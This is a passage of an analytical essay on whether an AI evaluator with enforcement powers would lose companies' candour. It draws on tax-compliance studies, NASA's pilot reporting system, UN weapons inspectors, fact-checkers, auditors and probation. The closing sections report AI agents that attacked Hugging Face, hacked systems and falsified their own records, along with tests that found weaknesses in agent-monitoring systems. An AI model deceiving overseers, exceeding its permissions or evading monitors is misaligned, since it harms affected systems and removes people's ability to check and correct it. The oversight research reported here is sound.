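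In the second test, 127 self-employed people read the same descriptions and answered questions online. Some questions were about cheating that the authorities would be very unlikely to detect, such as claiming dinners with friends as business meals. On a seven-point scale, willingness to cheat was highest (4.70) when the authorities were powerful and distrusted, and lowest (3.58) when they were powerful and trusted. Results for weak authorities fell in between. Of the findings in these studies, this one best supports the fear that an evaluator with an enforcement role will see very little beyond what it can find for itself. But it applies only to an evaluator that companies already distrust. The researchers also recruited the participants through acquaintances and an online forum, and the participants only reported what they would do.

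A larger study got a different result. Kogler, Batrancea and colleagues (2013), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance*, gave similar descriptions to 1,319 students in Austria, Hungary, Romania and Russia. The students were most willing to cheat when the authorities were distrusted and weak. They also trusted powerful authorities more than weak ones (an average of 4.67 versus 3.88 on a nine-point scale). Kogler and colleagues suggest that students, who have little experience of paying taxes, may have judged the opportunities to cheat differently from the self-employed, which is plausible but was proposed after the results were known.

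The two studies agree more closely on voluntary compliance. When the authorities were distrusted, adding power lowered voluntary compliance from 5.88 to 5.46 among the students in four countries, and from 4.29 to 3.60 among the self-employed, who used a shorter scale. When the authorities were trusted, adding power did not reduce it in either group.

Hofmann, Gangl and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Tax Compliance through Coercive and Legitimate Power of Tax Authorities*, tested the two kinds of power separately. In their main test, 121 taxpayers read about an authority that was harsh or lenient, and either competent and open or incompetent and opaque. Competence and openness raised intended compliance by about 1.2 points on a six-point scale. Harshness raised it by about a quarter of a point, which was not statistically significant, and made no difference to reason-based trust, which rests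 on a judgement that the authority is competent and means well.

Harshness did not reduce automatic, unthinking trust either, although the theory predicts it should. This is weak evidence, because ratings of automatic trust were already below 2 out of 6 and had little room to fall. The harsh authority in the description also paid large rewards for correct tax returns, which may have made it more likeable.

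None of these studies tested what happens when an authority that people already trust becomes harsher, as METR would if it gained the power to fine companies. Gangl, van Dijk and colleagues tested this in *Building versus maintaining a perceived confidence-based tax climate* (2020), with 199 citizens and then with 263 students. Participants read that taxpayers and authorities in an invented country were either hostile to each other or trusted each other. They then read that a new government had changed how the tax office worked.

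When the new tax office was professional and punished heavily, a hostile relationship improved and a trusting one got worse. Among the citizens, ratings of mutual trust and cooperation rose from 2.09 to 4.02 out of 7 in the hostile case and fell from 5.39 to 3.72 in the trusting case. The students showed the same pattern. When the office was professional but its penalties were light, a trusting relationship barely changed, going from 5.81 to 5.69.

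These figures suggest that participants may simply have judged the new office on its description, since ratings of the strict, professional office ended up near 4 whatever the starting point. This is a simpler reading than the one Gangl and colleagues prefer, that history changes how people interpret power. The description of heavy penalties also presented accurate tax returns as a minor concern for the office, which makes the office sound unfair. In the trusting case, people's stated trust in the authority did not fall reliably, even though they saw the relationship as less cooperative. On either reading, a trusted authority that imposes heavy penalties loses some goodwill that it would have kept through professional conduct alone.

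Threats often work in field studies, which measure real payments. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of many experiments with messages to taxpayers, about a quarter of whom complied without any message. Simple reminders raised the chance of compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Messages about penalties or audits added another 3.2 points, and appeals to morality added 1.4. In Slovenia, *Tax compliance and information provision* (Doerrenberg and Schmitz, 2017) found tentative signs that mailing small firms a letter about the importance of tax and the likelihood of an audit raised compliance.

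Close supervision had a less encouraging result in Austria. In *Effects of supervision on tax compliance*, Gangl, Torgler and colleagues (2014) studied 1,721 new firms there. A tax auditor visited 93 of them, gave friendly advice and small gifts, and then checked their files every month for a year. These firms were 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to pay late than the others, which the tax office left alone.

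The researchers conclude that supervision crowded out the firms' own motivation to pay. But more than half of the supervised firms were restaurants and similar businesses, compared with 4% of the others, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for that difference. The researchers also mention that supervised firms may have learned that penalties for late payment were mild. In that case, the visits would have lowered the firms' estimate of L without reducing their goodwill.

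The experiments give more support to the claim that a distrusted authority's power reduces what people do willingly than to the broader claim that having power makes an authority lose trust, which has little support. Competent and open conduct raised reason-based trust wherever researchers varied it separately, while the effect of punishment ranged from harmful to helpful.

### Fair procedure and gradual penalties

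The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that authorities gain legitimacy largely through fair procedure. People accept a decision more readily, even one that goes against them, if the authority listened to them, applied the same rules to everyone, explained its reasons and treated them with respect. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy was a better predictor of whether they said they obeyed the law than their fear of punishment was.

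For an AI evaluator, fair procedure might mean publishing its criteria before testing, applying the same criteria to rival companies, and letting a company correct factual errors in a draft. A company can have this right to reply without gaining editorial control. These procedures also matter to the public, because a company could be satisfied with a process that no outsider can inspect.

The Chicago study cannot show that fair treatment *causes* obedience, and experiments with police have had mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle, Tyler and colleagues randomly assigned some officers to follow a respectful, explanatory script at roadside breath tests, and drivers who heard it viewed the police more favourably. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them fell, so scripted courtesy evidently isn't enough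 to produce legitimacy.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a pyramid of responses, in which a regulator starts with persuasion, moves up through warnings and fines to withdrawing a licence, and moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom because the company knows it could lose its licence.

In the log example, this makes L depend on how the company behaves. If a company that reports a fault promptly faces a penalty of 20 instead of 100, its expected penalty at q = 0.2 is 4. That is less than the benefit of 10, so it shares the log even without a legal duty. A company that hides the fault or refuses to fix it still faces the heavy penalty.

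The scheme needs a regulator with discretion, which makes favouritism possible. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that repeated bargaining between a regulator and the same company makes capture more likely. They propose giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations. AI companies would probably resist this strongly.

### When the suspect is a customer or an employee

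The fear that policing destroys candour is weakest in misuse cases where the company is the victim, or at least not the suspect. Suppose a log shows a customer using a model to run a fraud. The company may welcome help finding and removing that customer, so V could be high and L low. With V = 10 and L = 20, the company would share the log even if q were 0.4.

A company has a reason to withhold information from an evaluator when a customer's successful misuse of its model reflects badly on it. If someone got help with a pathogen from a model whose safeguards the company had publicly praised, the log would incriminate the customer and also show that the safeguards failed. The company might then welcome an evaluator that looks for dangerous customers but not disclose how those customers got past the safeguards.

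When the suspect is an employee, the company and its staff may want different things. Managers may welcome help in catching an engineer who misuses an unreleased model. But the engineers an evaluator hopes to interview have their own V, q and L, and they could lose a friend or a job by reporting a colleague. The company could then remain candid in its official dealings with the evaluator while its engineers stop talking informally, which might suit managers who prefer that their staff say little to outsiders.

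The power to punish could raise or lower public trust in an evaluator. Kirchler and colleagues expect honest taxpayers to trust an authority more when it catches cheats, and law-abiding customers might likewise trust an evaluator more when it catches fraudsters. But those customers might also object to an outside organisation searching their conversations. The evaluator's impartiality is also at risk, because if it works with a company's security team every week, it is doing the company a service and may come to see the team's problems from the company's side. An informed outsider could fairly ask whether it would be equally tough on the company's own failures.

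### How far the evidence carries over to AI companies

A tax office can audit taxpayers, who are numerous and individually weak, without their permission. By contrast, only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they decide whether most evaluators get access. Today's evaluators therefore have very little power, and under the framework, trust should matter most to cooperation when power is low. The experiments provide less evidence about what happens when an authority is weaker than the party it examines.

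A tax office can carry on after losing one restaurant's goodwill, but an evaluator that falls out with one of five leading companies can no longer examine a fifth of the field. The threat at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, withdrawing a company's licence, is also less believable when the government relies on that company. Large companies might still respond to softer methods. *Cooperative tax compliance* (Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher, 2014) describes several European countries adopting cooperative programmes with taxpayers, under names such as "horizontal monitoring".

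Lawyers and executives may be involved in a company's decision to share a log, and they probably reason more as the formula assumes than as a student who feels distrusted would. The size of penalties and the chance of discovery may matter more to them than the evaluator's manner. The psychological findings seem more likely to hold for individual engineers, whose willingness to talk is the part of candour that a legal duty is least able to secure.

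Most of the tax experiments also measure how much people choose to pay, which is simpler than candour. A taxpayer in Varosia knows the correct bill, but an AI company may not know whether a strange log matters, and can leave it unexamined without deciding to hide it.

Tax research also doesn't separate the trust of the person inspected from the trust of the public, because a taxpayer is both. For an AI evaluator, the company inspected and the public are different groups. The finding that students trusted powerful authorities more may therefore be evidence of how the public would react, but very little evidence of how companies would. An enforcement role could raise the public's trust in an evaluator while companies tell it less.

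## What happened in other fields when inspectors also enforced?

In the mid-1970s the US government asked pilots to report their own mistakes, first to an agency that could ground them and a year later to one that couldn't. The second agency received far more reports. This is about the closest historical test of whether people are less candid with an inspector who also enforces the rules, although the two schemes differed in other ways too.

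### Pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Only that airline's own pilots heard about the near miss, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

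In May 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, set up a scheme to collect reports of such near misses. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and waived punishment for most honest mistakes, but most aviation organisations opposed the scheme and it failed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces part of their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. In another scheme, which began in 1968, the FAA had withdrawn a promise of immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. Pilots therefore had reason to distrust the FAA because of its past conduct as well as its power to punish them.

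In April 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting safety reports to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots. Reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, and was soon getting more than 5,000 a year, though its designers had expected 2,000.

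ASRS staff first check each report for signs of a crime or an accident. If they find any, they send the report, with the sender's name, to the Justice Department or to accident investigators, and tell the sender. For any other report, an analyst may phone the sender to ask questions. The analyst then cuts off the strip with the sender's name, mails it back as proof of filing, and deletes any other details that could identify people or companies. By 1979 ASRS had handled more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

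Pilots also had two kinds of legal protection. *Use immunity* stops the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. *Transactional immunity* waives the penalty for the mistake itself, even if the FAA learns of the mistake from another source. At first the waiver covered everyone involved in a reported incident, including people who hadn't filed a report.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. They compromised, and since then the waiver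 has protected only the person who files, only for inadvertent violations, and only if that person has no recent violation on record. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

Reporting continued after the waiver was cut. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Much of that growth must come from increased air traffic, online forms and airlines that forward their own pilots' reports, so it doesn't show that the waiver was useless. But it does fit the view of Reynard, a former director of the system, who wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that such a system could conceivably start without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential.

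The waiver can't explain the jump in 1976 either, because the FAA's failed scheme had already offered one. Pilots now had to trust NASA instead of the FAA. But NASA also brought in an advisory committee of unions and trade associations, and those associations now urged their members to take part. Nobody can say how much of the tenfold rise came from removing the enforcer and how much came from involving these groups.

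Evidence from aviation is mixed. Many airlines run their own reporting programmes by agreement with the pilots' union and the FAA, which takes part and offers limited immunity. NASA's *ASRS* describes these programmes as useful, though it warns that people may be less forthcoming inside their own company. A regulator's involvement evidently doesn't silence everyone. But pilots must also pass medical examinations by doctors who act for the FAA, and an honest answer about depression can end a career. Darragh (2026), in *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why*, argues that decades of this taught pilots to hide things. It is an opinion piece, but the US Senate had just unanimously passed two bills to change how the FAA handles mental health and medication.

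NASA's lack of power is also a drawback, because it can warn an airport or the FAA about a hazard but can't order anyone to fix it. In the months before a fatal runway collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, pilots had sent ASRS repeated, candid warnings about overstretched controllers there. "Please do something," one wrote, according to Geo News' *Plots warned of LaGuardia safety risks months before deadly runway crash* (2026). It is unknown whether a regulator that received the same reports directly would have acted on them.

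### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

ASRS kept reports candid by limiting where its information could go, but the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) did not manage to do the same. The UN Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, and gave it the right to go anywhere at any time.

UNSCOM had no secure budget at first. Governments lent it headquarters staff and inspectors, paid them, and supplied much of its equipment. Charles Duelfer, the deputy head, was on loan from the US State Department, as he says in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). The loans helped UNSCOM because very few people know how to make a biological weapon, and some countries sent their best experts. But the loans also made it easy for Iraq to say that the inspectors were working for Washington.

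In early 1999 newspapers reported that Iraq had been partly right. Accounts of the affair often merge two separate operations. In the first, UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, so it asked the United States to install equipment to intercept coded radio messages. According to press reports summarised in Arms Control Association's *UNSCOM Said to Aid U.S. Spying*, the United States also used what it heard about Saddam Hussein's security services to choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. In the second, according to Gellman (1999) in the Washington Post, US intelligence placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. Technicians had hidden extra antennas in the monitoring equipment, and what they collected had nothing to do with banned weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Panel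 on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

The second operation is more instructive for AI evaluators. If UNSCOM didn't know about the spying, it can't have swayed UNSCOM's judgement about weapons, so UNSCOM may have remained independent in fact. It still lost independence in appearance, because an informed outsider now knew that somebody was using inspections for another purpose.

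The spying does not explain all of Iraq's hostility. Iraq had hidden weapons and secretly destroyed evidence from 1991, years before newspapers reported the spying, and the inspectors had already left by the time those reports appeared. Iraq also believed that inspections were a pretext for keeping economic sanctions permanently. A country with something to hide would have resisted even impartial inspectors, but the suspicion of spying gave Iraq an excuse that other governments could take seriously.

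The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). A UN panel had recommended most of the changes. The new inspectors were UN employees, although UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the panel said intelligence should flow "one-way only", from governments to the inspectors. The panel also wanted inspectors to keep their public comments factual and leave political judgements to the Security Council. Training now covered Iraqi culture and history.

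When UNMOVIC entered Iraq in late 2002, it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days. Iraq let it into every site it asked to visit, which UNSCOM had never achieved. But an invasion force was gathering on Iraq's borders, and the Security Council had just voted unanimously to threaten serious measures. The Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* attributes the inspectors' access to these pressures, which probably mattered more than the new employment contracts.

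They did less to make Iraq candid. Iraq obstructed private interviews with its scientists and left at least 100 of the inspectors' questions unanswered. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said Iraq cooperated well on process but not on substance. An AI company could likewise give an evaluator every log-in it asked for while its engineers volunteered nothing.

UNMOVIC found no banned weapons beyond a few old chemical shells and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range. US officials belittled its work, but a much larger American search after the invasion did not overturn its conclusions. UNMOVIC was impartial and right, yet for a time Iraq was not candid with it and the United States, its most powerful sponsor, lacked confidence in it. UNMOVIC's review, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, concludes that an inspection agency must be independent and "be seen to be totally independent". UNMOVIC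 was judging its predecessor and had an interest in finding its own staffing rules better, but the review also admits that borrowed experts were often excellent.

### Facebook's fact-checkers

UNSCOM's damaging second job was secret, but Facebook's outside fact-checkers did theirs in public. In December 2016 the company, now called Meta, began asking independent fact-checking organisations to rate posts that might be false. It paid them and required them to be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets a code of non-partisanship and openness about funding. The fact-checkers are the nearest precedent for a misuse-policing role because they judged a company's users rather than the company itself.

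Before the programme, a fact-check was an article that readers could ignore. Under the programme, Facebook showed a post to fewer people if a fact-checker rated it "false". Facebook said in 2018 that this cut a post's future views by more than 80% on average. Pages that repeatedly shared false stories could also lose the right to advertise. A publisher that wanted its audience back had to correct the story or persuade the fact-checker to change the rating.

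Publishers soon treated the ratings as punishment. In September 2018 the conservative magazine The Weekly Standard, then one of Facebook's fact-checkers, rated an article by the liberal site ThinkProgress false. The headline claimed that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, had said he would overturn the ruling that protected abortion rights. The dispute was over the word "said", and ThinkProgress defended the article as a fair reading of his testimony. But the rating also reduced the article's readership, so ThinkProgress objected that Facebook had given a political rival power over its traffic.

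Most later complaints came from conservatives. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". Meta would instead let users write and rate corrections through a system called Community Notes.

The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed or hidden anything. They had published ratings with their reasons, and Meta had decided what a rating would do to a post. Aaron Sharockman, who ran the fact-checking site PolitiFact, said that if Meta disliked the penalties it should blame itself. Meta had also barred the fact-checkers from rating politicians' own posts. All this is accurate, but the formal division of labour did little to protect them. An evaluator required to pass findings to a licensing agency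 could also say that it only reports and somebody else punishes, and people might be just as reluctant to believe it.

In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 48% of American adults thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, with 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats holding that view. But the survey covered fact-checkers in general, so it can't show that Facebook's penalties caused the distrust. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found during the 2014 election campaign, before Facebook's programme existed, that Republicans viewed fact-checking less favourably than Democrats did. Supporting Zuckerberg's claim about destroyed trust would require a comparison over time, which these surveys don't provide.

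Unequal penalties don't prove bias. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were far more likely to be suspended later than those who had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. A neutral enforcer would therefore have punished one side more, and that side would have had good reason to doubt its neutrality. The same could happen to an AI evaluator if one company's models are less safe than its rivals'.

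Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with more than 14,000 participants in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. Labels cut belief in false headlines by about 28% overall, and by about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs found that Americans on both the left and right trusted a note that gave context more than a bare warning flag, mostly because of the context rather than because other users had written the note.

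Politics may explain the closure better than any loss of trust. Zuckerberg announced it two weeks before the inauguration of Donald Trump, who had threatened him with prison. When asked whether his threats had led to the change, Trump said, "Probably." The fact-checkers had come to depend on Meta to fund them and to act on their ratings, and Meta could stop doing both when the ratings became a liability.

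### Auditors who must report their clients

Financial auditors have a narrower enforcement role. Since 1995, US law has required an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company to tell senior managers, and then the board if the managers do nothing. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The auditor must inform the SEC only if the board fails to do so.

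Auditors almost never file such reports. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 29 from the start of 1996 to May 2003, a period that includes the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The count may be low because the threat of a report makes companies fix problems when an auditor objects, or because auditors avoid reaching firm conclusions that would oblige them to report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) makes the second explanation more plausible. Among 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, auditors brought only about one in ten to light, fewer than employees did.

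British experience suggests that requiring auditors to report works better than merely permitting it. A 1987 law allowed bank auditors to take their concerns to the Bank of England without breaching confidentiality. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International over a huge fraud. The official inquiry by Lord Justice Bingham recommended turning the right to report into a duty, which Parliament did in 1994. A duty means auditors don't have to justify to the client why they chose to report, because they can point to the law.

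It is harder to establish whether clients hide more from auditors who might report them. The US Supreme Court considered a version of this question in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), when the tax authority demanded an auditor's private notes on how much extra tax an oil company might owe. A lower court had protected the notes, fearing that companies would otherwise stop being frank with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that a company that holds back risks a qualified opinion, a public statement that the auditor could not fully approve its accounts. It added that investors would lose faith in an auditor they saw as the client's advocate.

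The first half of that argument depends on the law requiring listed companies to be audited. An AI company under no such requirement can drop a troublesome evaluator and release its model anyway. The second half applies more easily to AI, because the public has the same reason to doubt an evaluator that keeps a company's secrets.

A duty to report can also produce too many reports. Előd Takáts (2011) shows why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a mathematical model of banks that must report suspected money laundering. If the fine for missing a case is high and a false alarm costs nothing, a bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. Legislators who want AI evaluators to report "serious incidents" will have to define that term narrowly enough to avoid this.

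### Workplaces that inspectors can fine

If people always hid information from inspectors with the power to punish, workplaces with powerful inspectors should be dangerous. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, can inspect without warning and fine employers, and for years it chose some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

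Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to those not inspected, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. Because the workplaces were selected for inspection at random, the result is far more reliable than a comparison between firms that regulators had singled out and other firms.

The safety improvement was probably real, and not just a result of inspected firms discouraging workers from filing claims. Discouragement would mostly suppress claims for minor injuries, since a crushed hand is hard to conceal, yet costs fell by much more than the number of claims. But the study measured safety, not employers' candour or their opinion of the inspectors, and an inspector can spot an unguarded saw even if the employer dislikes them. The agency also runs a separate free advice service whose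 consultants issue no fines, which suggests it accepts that some employers won't speak freely to someone who can fine them.

Environmental regulation offers evidence on whether enforcement discourages candour. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected or otherwise pursued them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies always disclose less to a regulator that can punish them, and it is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties would predict.

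Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found itself in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. The self-reported violations were typically minor, often just missing paperwork. A company threatened with enforcement may therefore disclose many small violations while withholding a large one, and an evaluator that counted disclosures would mistake this for openness.

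### Probation officers who help and control

Probation officers hold both roles. They help people convicted of crimes find treatment, housing or work, and they can also start the process that sends those people to jail. Someone who admits to using drugs might be offered treatment or might be jailed.

For *Assessing Relationship Quality in Mandated Community Treatment*, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (2007) studied 90 probationers with mental disorders. They developed a questionnaire on how caring and fair the officer was, how much the officer and probationer trusted each other, and how tough the officer was. Probationers who had good relationships with their officers tended to commit fewer later violations. The officers who did well were firm as well as fair and caring, so they hadn't earned trust by giving up control. Toughness, meaning expecting the worst and punishing readily, went with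 worse results. This matches the tax researchers' distinction between coercive and legitimate power, but the evidence here comes from real officers with real powers.

*Firm, Fair, and Caring Officer-Offender Relationships Protect Against Supervision Failure* (Patrick Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues, 2012) followed 109 people on parole. A better relationship with the supervising officer predicted fewer arrests, even after the researchers allowed for each person's personality and risk of reoffending. They made these adjustments to try to rule out the possibility that people who are doing well simply like their officers more.

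A larger study compared 359 people with serious mental illness in two places, one with ordinary probation and one with specially trained officers who worked closely with treatment services. In *Comparing Public Safety Outcomes for Traditional Probation vs Specialty Mental Health Probation* (2017), Skeem, Sarah Manchak and Lina Montoya estimated that 52% of those on ordinary probation were arrested again within two years, against 29% of those with specially trained officers. The specially trained officers also had much smaller caseloads, and people were not randomly assigned to the two places, so the officers' manner can't explain the whole difference.

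Of these cases, probation is the most encouraging for AI evaluators but also the least similar to their situation. A probationer can't choose another officer, has little power, and meets with the same person for months. An embedded evaluator might build that kind of relationship with an engineer, but it is harder to imagine one with a company's legal department.

### What separates the cases

Whether an inspector relies on people to volunteer information seems to matter more to trust than whether it can punish them. The power to punish does not separate the inspectors that kept trust from those that lost it. Facebook's fact-checkers couldn't punish anybody themselves and lost the confidence of much of the public, while UNMOVIC was backed by military force and got into every site it asked to inspect. Cal/OSHA can find most hazards by looking, but only the pilots involved may know how close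 two aircraft came to colliding. An evaluator that tests a finished model is more like Cal/OSHA. An evaluator that wants engineers to share unrecorded doubts has much more to lose from an enforcement role, because it relies on voluntary reports, as NASA does with pilots.

Another difference is whether people know in advance where their information can go. ASRS passes crimes and accidents to the authorities, yet it still receives thousands of reports a month in which people admit mistakes, because the exceptions are few and its staff have kept to them. American auditors' duty to report is similarly narrow. Iraq, however, could not know who else was receiving what inspectors learned. This matters for policing misuse, since an engineer might accept that an evaluator must report a colleague who sells a model's secrets, provided the evaluator can't pass on everything else it hears.

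The rules that encourage candour may differ from those that build public trust. In October 2026 the FAA exempted safety information that companies share with it through a government-industry partnership from public-records requests, because companies might otherwise withhold it, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The agency can still publish summaries without names. Airlines may well share more under that rule, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether the FAA acted on the information.

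Who sets the penalty also matters. The fact-checkers took the blame for a punishment that Meta had designed and could change at will, and they could not reduce it for an honest error. A probation officer, by contrast, can respond to a missed appointment with a warning, and the FAA can record a pilot's violation without suspending the licence. If every adverse finding by an AI evaluator automatically delayed a launch, the evaluator would be in the fact-checkers' position, with far more money depending on each finding.

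## Have AI companies trusted evaluators less as their role has grown?

In late 2025 OpenAI mostly wanted outsiders to test its models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical abilities and safeguards. By the end of 2026 the company had let outsiders investigate one of its worst accidents and read some of its internal code, and it had signed up four organisations as embedded assessors. None of them could fine OpenAI or delay a launch, so their own power to punish can't explain its wariness of them.

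Anthropic had already let an outsider examine systems other than its models. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and let him question staff. He found several new weaknesses, but none seriously undermined Anthropic's main claims about the risk of sabotage.

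Evaluators' work then extended to incidents. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the most serious incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

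### What OpenAI let METR see after the attack

OpenAI granted part of this on 29 July, when it agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Greenblatt was working for METR under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven agreed questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six closely resembled questions from METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the agents' test had encouraged them to misbehave.

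The agreement didn't cover several of METR's other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. The researchers couldn't run the internal model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too.

OpenAI originally planned for two days on site. METR's researchers started with about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents thought and did, then asked for more and got about 200. On 3 August METR made an optional request for much broader data, and OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because of the time needed. METR then traced a sample of the agents' messages and found that most came from agents whose transcripts it didn't have. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that METR's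 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the researchers back for a third visit with about 1,200 transcripts. The researchers learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

OpenAI gathered data that made the company look worse, which is good evidence of candour. But the researchers had no right to a third visit. If OpenAI had kept to two days, METR would have published a vaguer and probably milder account, with a warning that it might be missing important events.

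METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR revised their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

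According to a footnote, METR's researchers were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. It was concerned about the future of outside investigation as a whole, as well as its own chance of being invited back. The broader concern is more public-spirited, but it creates the same pressure to write a report that companies will find acceptable.

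The limits on scope also affected what the public could learn. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through systems for two months, while the investigation covered a single week. The agreed period actually began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from the week of the attack. On the day METR's report came out, OpenAI published its own 38-page report, which covered the full two months in less depth. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking it was outside METR's remit.

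### A deeper look with less to publish

Meanwhile, METR and Redwood were running a pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

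METR and Redwood found weaknesses and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

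METR therefore had two very different arrangements with OpenAI in the same summer. Its incident investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied and published 91 pages, while its pilot researcher saw much more of OpenAI's internal systems but could say much less. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. METR and Redwood also said that the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. But security is a poor reason to hide that a redaction exists. Readers who know that something is missing can discount the summary accordingly.

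### Three dismissals

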